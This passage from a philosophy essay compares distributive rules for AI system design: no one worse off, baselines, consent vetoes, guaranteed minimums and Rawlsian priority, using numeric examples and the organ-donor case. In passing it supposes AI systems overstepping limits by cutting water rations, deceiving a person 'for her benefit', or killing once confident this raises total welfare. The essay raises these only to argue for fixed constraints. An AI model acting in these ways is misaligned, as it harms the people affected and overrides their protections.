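The second half is less convincing. Without growth, dividing the 100 units equally would raise total well-being by 18.5, because nine people would each go from 1 unit to 10. The rule forbids this. It therefore gives up the most well-being when wealth is scarce, and here it protects a man with 91 units from nine people who have almost nothing. Whether he needs that protection depends on whether taking his wealth would wrong him, which utilitarians and their critics dispute.

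The argument is much stronger if the rule protects life and liberty rather than property. Few people think the visitor's claim to his organs matters less because organs are scarce. Rawls's worry about mistaken calculations is also especially serious for a powerful AI system, since a single error could harm millions of people before anyone noticed.

#### Worse off than what?

To enforce the rule, someone has to decide what each person would otherwise have had. If the standard is a world without AI, the system best able to estimate this may be the one the rule is supposed to restrain, and the rule would let it take more if its estimate were lower.

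Designers could instead compare each action with what would happen if the system did nothing. This works only until people depend on the system. If a city relies on AI to run its water supply, the taps run dry when the system does nothing. The system could then halve everyone's water ration and still leave them better off than if it had done nothing.

Protecting whatever each person currently has would prevent that. But it would also protect a thief's loot, and it would have forbidden the abolition of slavery, because abolition made slaveholders worse off.

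Rawls uses an equal division as his baseline. If ten people share 500 units, each can object to any arrangement that leaves them with less than 50, which gives those who benefit least a kind of veto. This baseline doesn't require guessing what the world would be like without AI, and it doesn't protect slaveholders. But it no longer guarantees that nobody loses, since the man who started with 91 units could end up with 50.

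#### Who gets a veto?

If the rule requires everyone's consent, one person can block a change that helps everyone else. Even if each person had only a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, a plan that needed consent from a million people, each deciding independently, would have a 37 percent chance of going ahead. With eight billion people, it would have practically no chance. Some would refuse because they objected to the plan, and others because they expected to be paid to agree.

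Chappell and Meissner argue in *The Separateness of Persons Objection* that respecting people doesn't require giving them a veto they would be wrong to use. If a man has a duty to accept a small loss to save a child, his refusal doesn't settle whether others may impose it on him. This is plausible for small losses, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever decides what people's duties are.

The system could instead ignore consent and check only whether each person ends up better off. Nobody could then hold out for a larger payment. But the system would decide what was good for each person, and someone it deceived for her own benefit would have no protection.

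#### Small losses and large disasters

Suppose a river is about to flood a town of 10,000 people, and an AI system can save it only by flooding a farmer's field. The rule forbids this if it applies before the farmer is compensated. A better rule would let the system flood the field and then pay him more than his crop was worth, which a rich world could easily afford. But money could not make up for the loss if his daughter was asleep in the field and the flood killed her.

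A rule applied separately to each decision can also harm the people it protects. Chappell and Meissner describe an argument by Parfit about the principle that we should give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of other people an extra minute each. In a community of just over a million people, following this principle once for each person gives everyone one extra year. Giving everyone else a minute each time would give everyone about two extra years, because a year is about half a million minutes.

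An AI system that made millions of decisions would constantly be in this position, so its designers should probably judge its treatment of a person by the combined effect of many decisions, at least when the losses are small and fall on different people each time. This approach wouldn't justify killing the visitor, who wouldn't be alive to benefit from later decisions.

The designers might allow small losses that prevent a disaster, but they would need to limit the running total as well as each loss. Someone who lost 1 percent of her wealth every year would have about 61 percent of it left after 50 years.

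### Would a minimum work better?

A system could instead guarantee everyone a minimum, or give priority to whoever is worst off. In the following example, three people have the levels of well-being in the first row, and a system must choose one of the other four options. The last column shows which rule leads to each choice. If a rule allows several options, the system picks the one with the highest total.

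| Option | Ana | Ben | Carl | Total | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 10 | 40 | 60 | |
| A | 8 | 60 | 60 | 128 | Highest total |
| B | 12 | 45 | 50 | 107 | Nobody worse off than now |
| C | 20 | 50 | 35 | 105 | Nobody below 20 |
| D | 25 | 26 | 27 | 78 | Worst-off person as well off as possible |

The guaranteed minimum reduces the total by only 2 units more than the rule against making anyone worse off, and it gives Ana 8 units more. It makes Carl worse off, but he remains well above the minimum. Applying it doesn't require knowing what anyone had before, and nobody can block a loss that still leaves them with plenty.

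Absolute priority for the worst off imposes larger losses on others. Moving from C to D gives Ana 5 more units and leaves Ben and Carl with 32 fewer between them. Chappell and Meissner point out that, taken literally, this rule could favor giving a lollipop to the most miserable person on Earth over preventing a nuclear war that wouldn't affect that person.

Parfit's milder version gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, but enough benefits to others can still outweigh those benefits. The outcome then depends on the weights. If the system adds up the square roots of people's well-being, it chooses A, which leaves Ana worse off than she is now. If it adds up the logarithms, which give her more weight, it chooses C. Even with logarithms, a large enough gain for Ben and Carl would lead it to choose A.

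If the guaranteed minimum is a level of well-being, the system might spend everything on someone with severe depression whom no treatment can help. It therefore makes more sense to guarantee things that a society can provide, such as income, medical care and legal protection. After a disaster, there might not be enough of even these for everyone, and the system would need another rule for deciding who goes without.

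A guaranteed income would not protect the hospital visitor either. He needs a rule against killing him. The five patients are also about to fall below any reasonable minimum, so a system that tried to keep as many people as possible above that minimum would take the visitor's organs. The rule therefore has to forbid the system from pushing anyone below the minimum, even if doing so would keep more people above it.

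Rawls's theory combines similar protections. It puts basic liberties first, so nobody can trade them for economic gains, and aims to guarantee everyone a satisfactory minimum. Rawls thinks people who are sure of such a minimum may have little reason to risk it for more. If AI made everyone rich, this would probably be true of more people than ever.

A utilitarian might build these limits into an AI system too, for the same kind of reason Hare wanted people to keep their intuition against slavery. She might doubt the system's calculations or fear that others could misuse it. But the system would need to treat the limits as fixed. If it followed them only as a means to the highest total, it would kill the visitor once it was confident enough that his death would raise that total.
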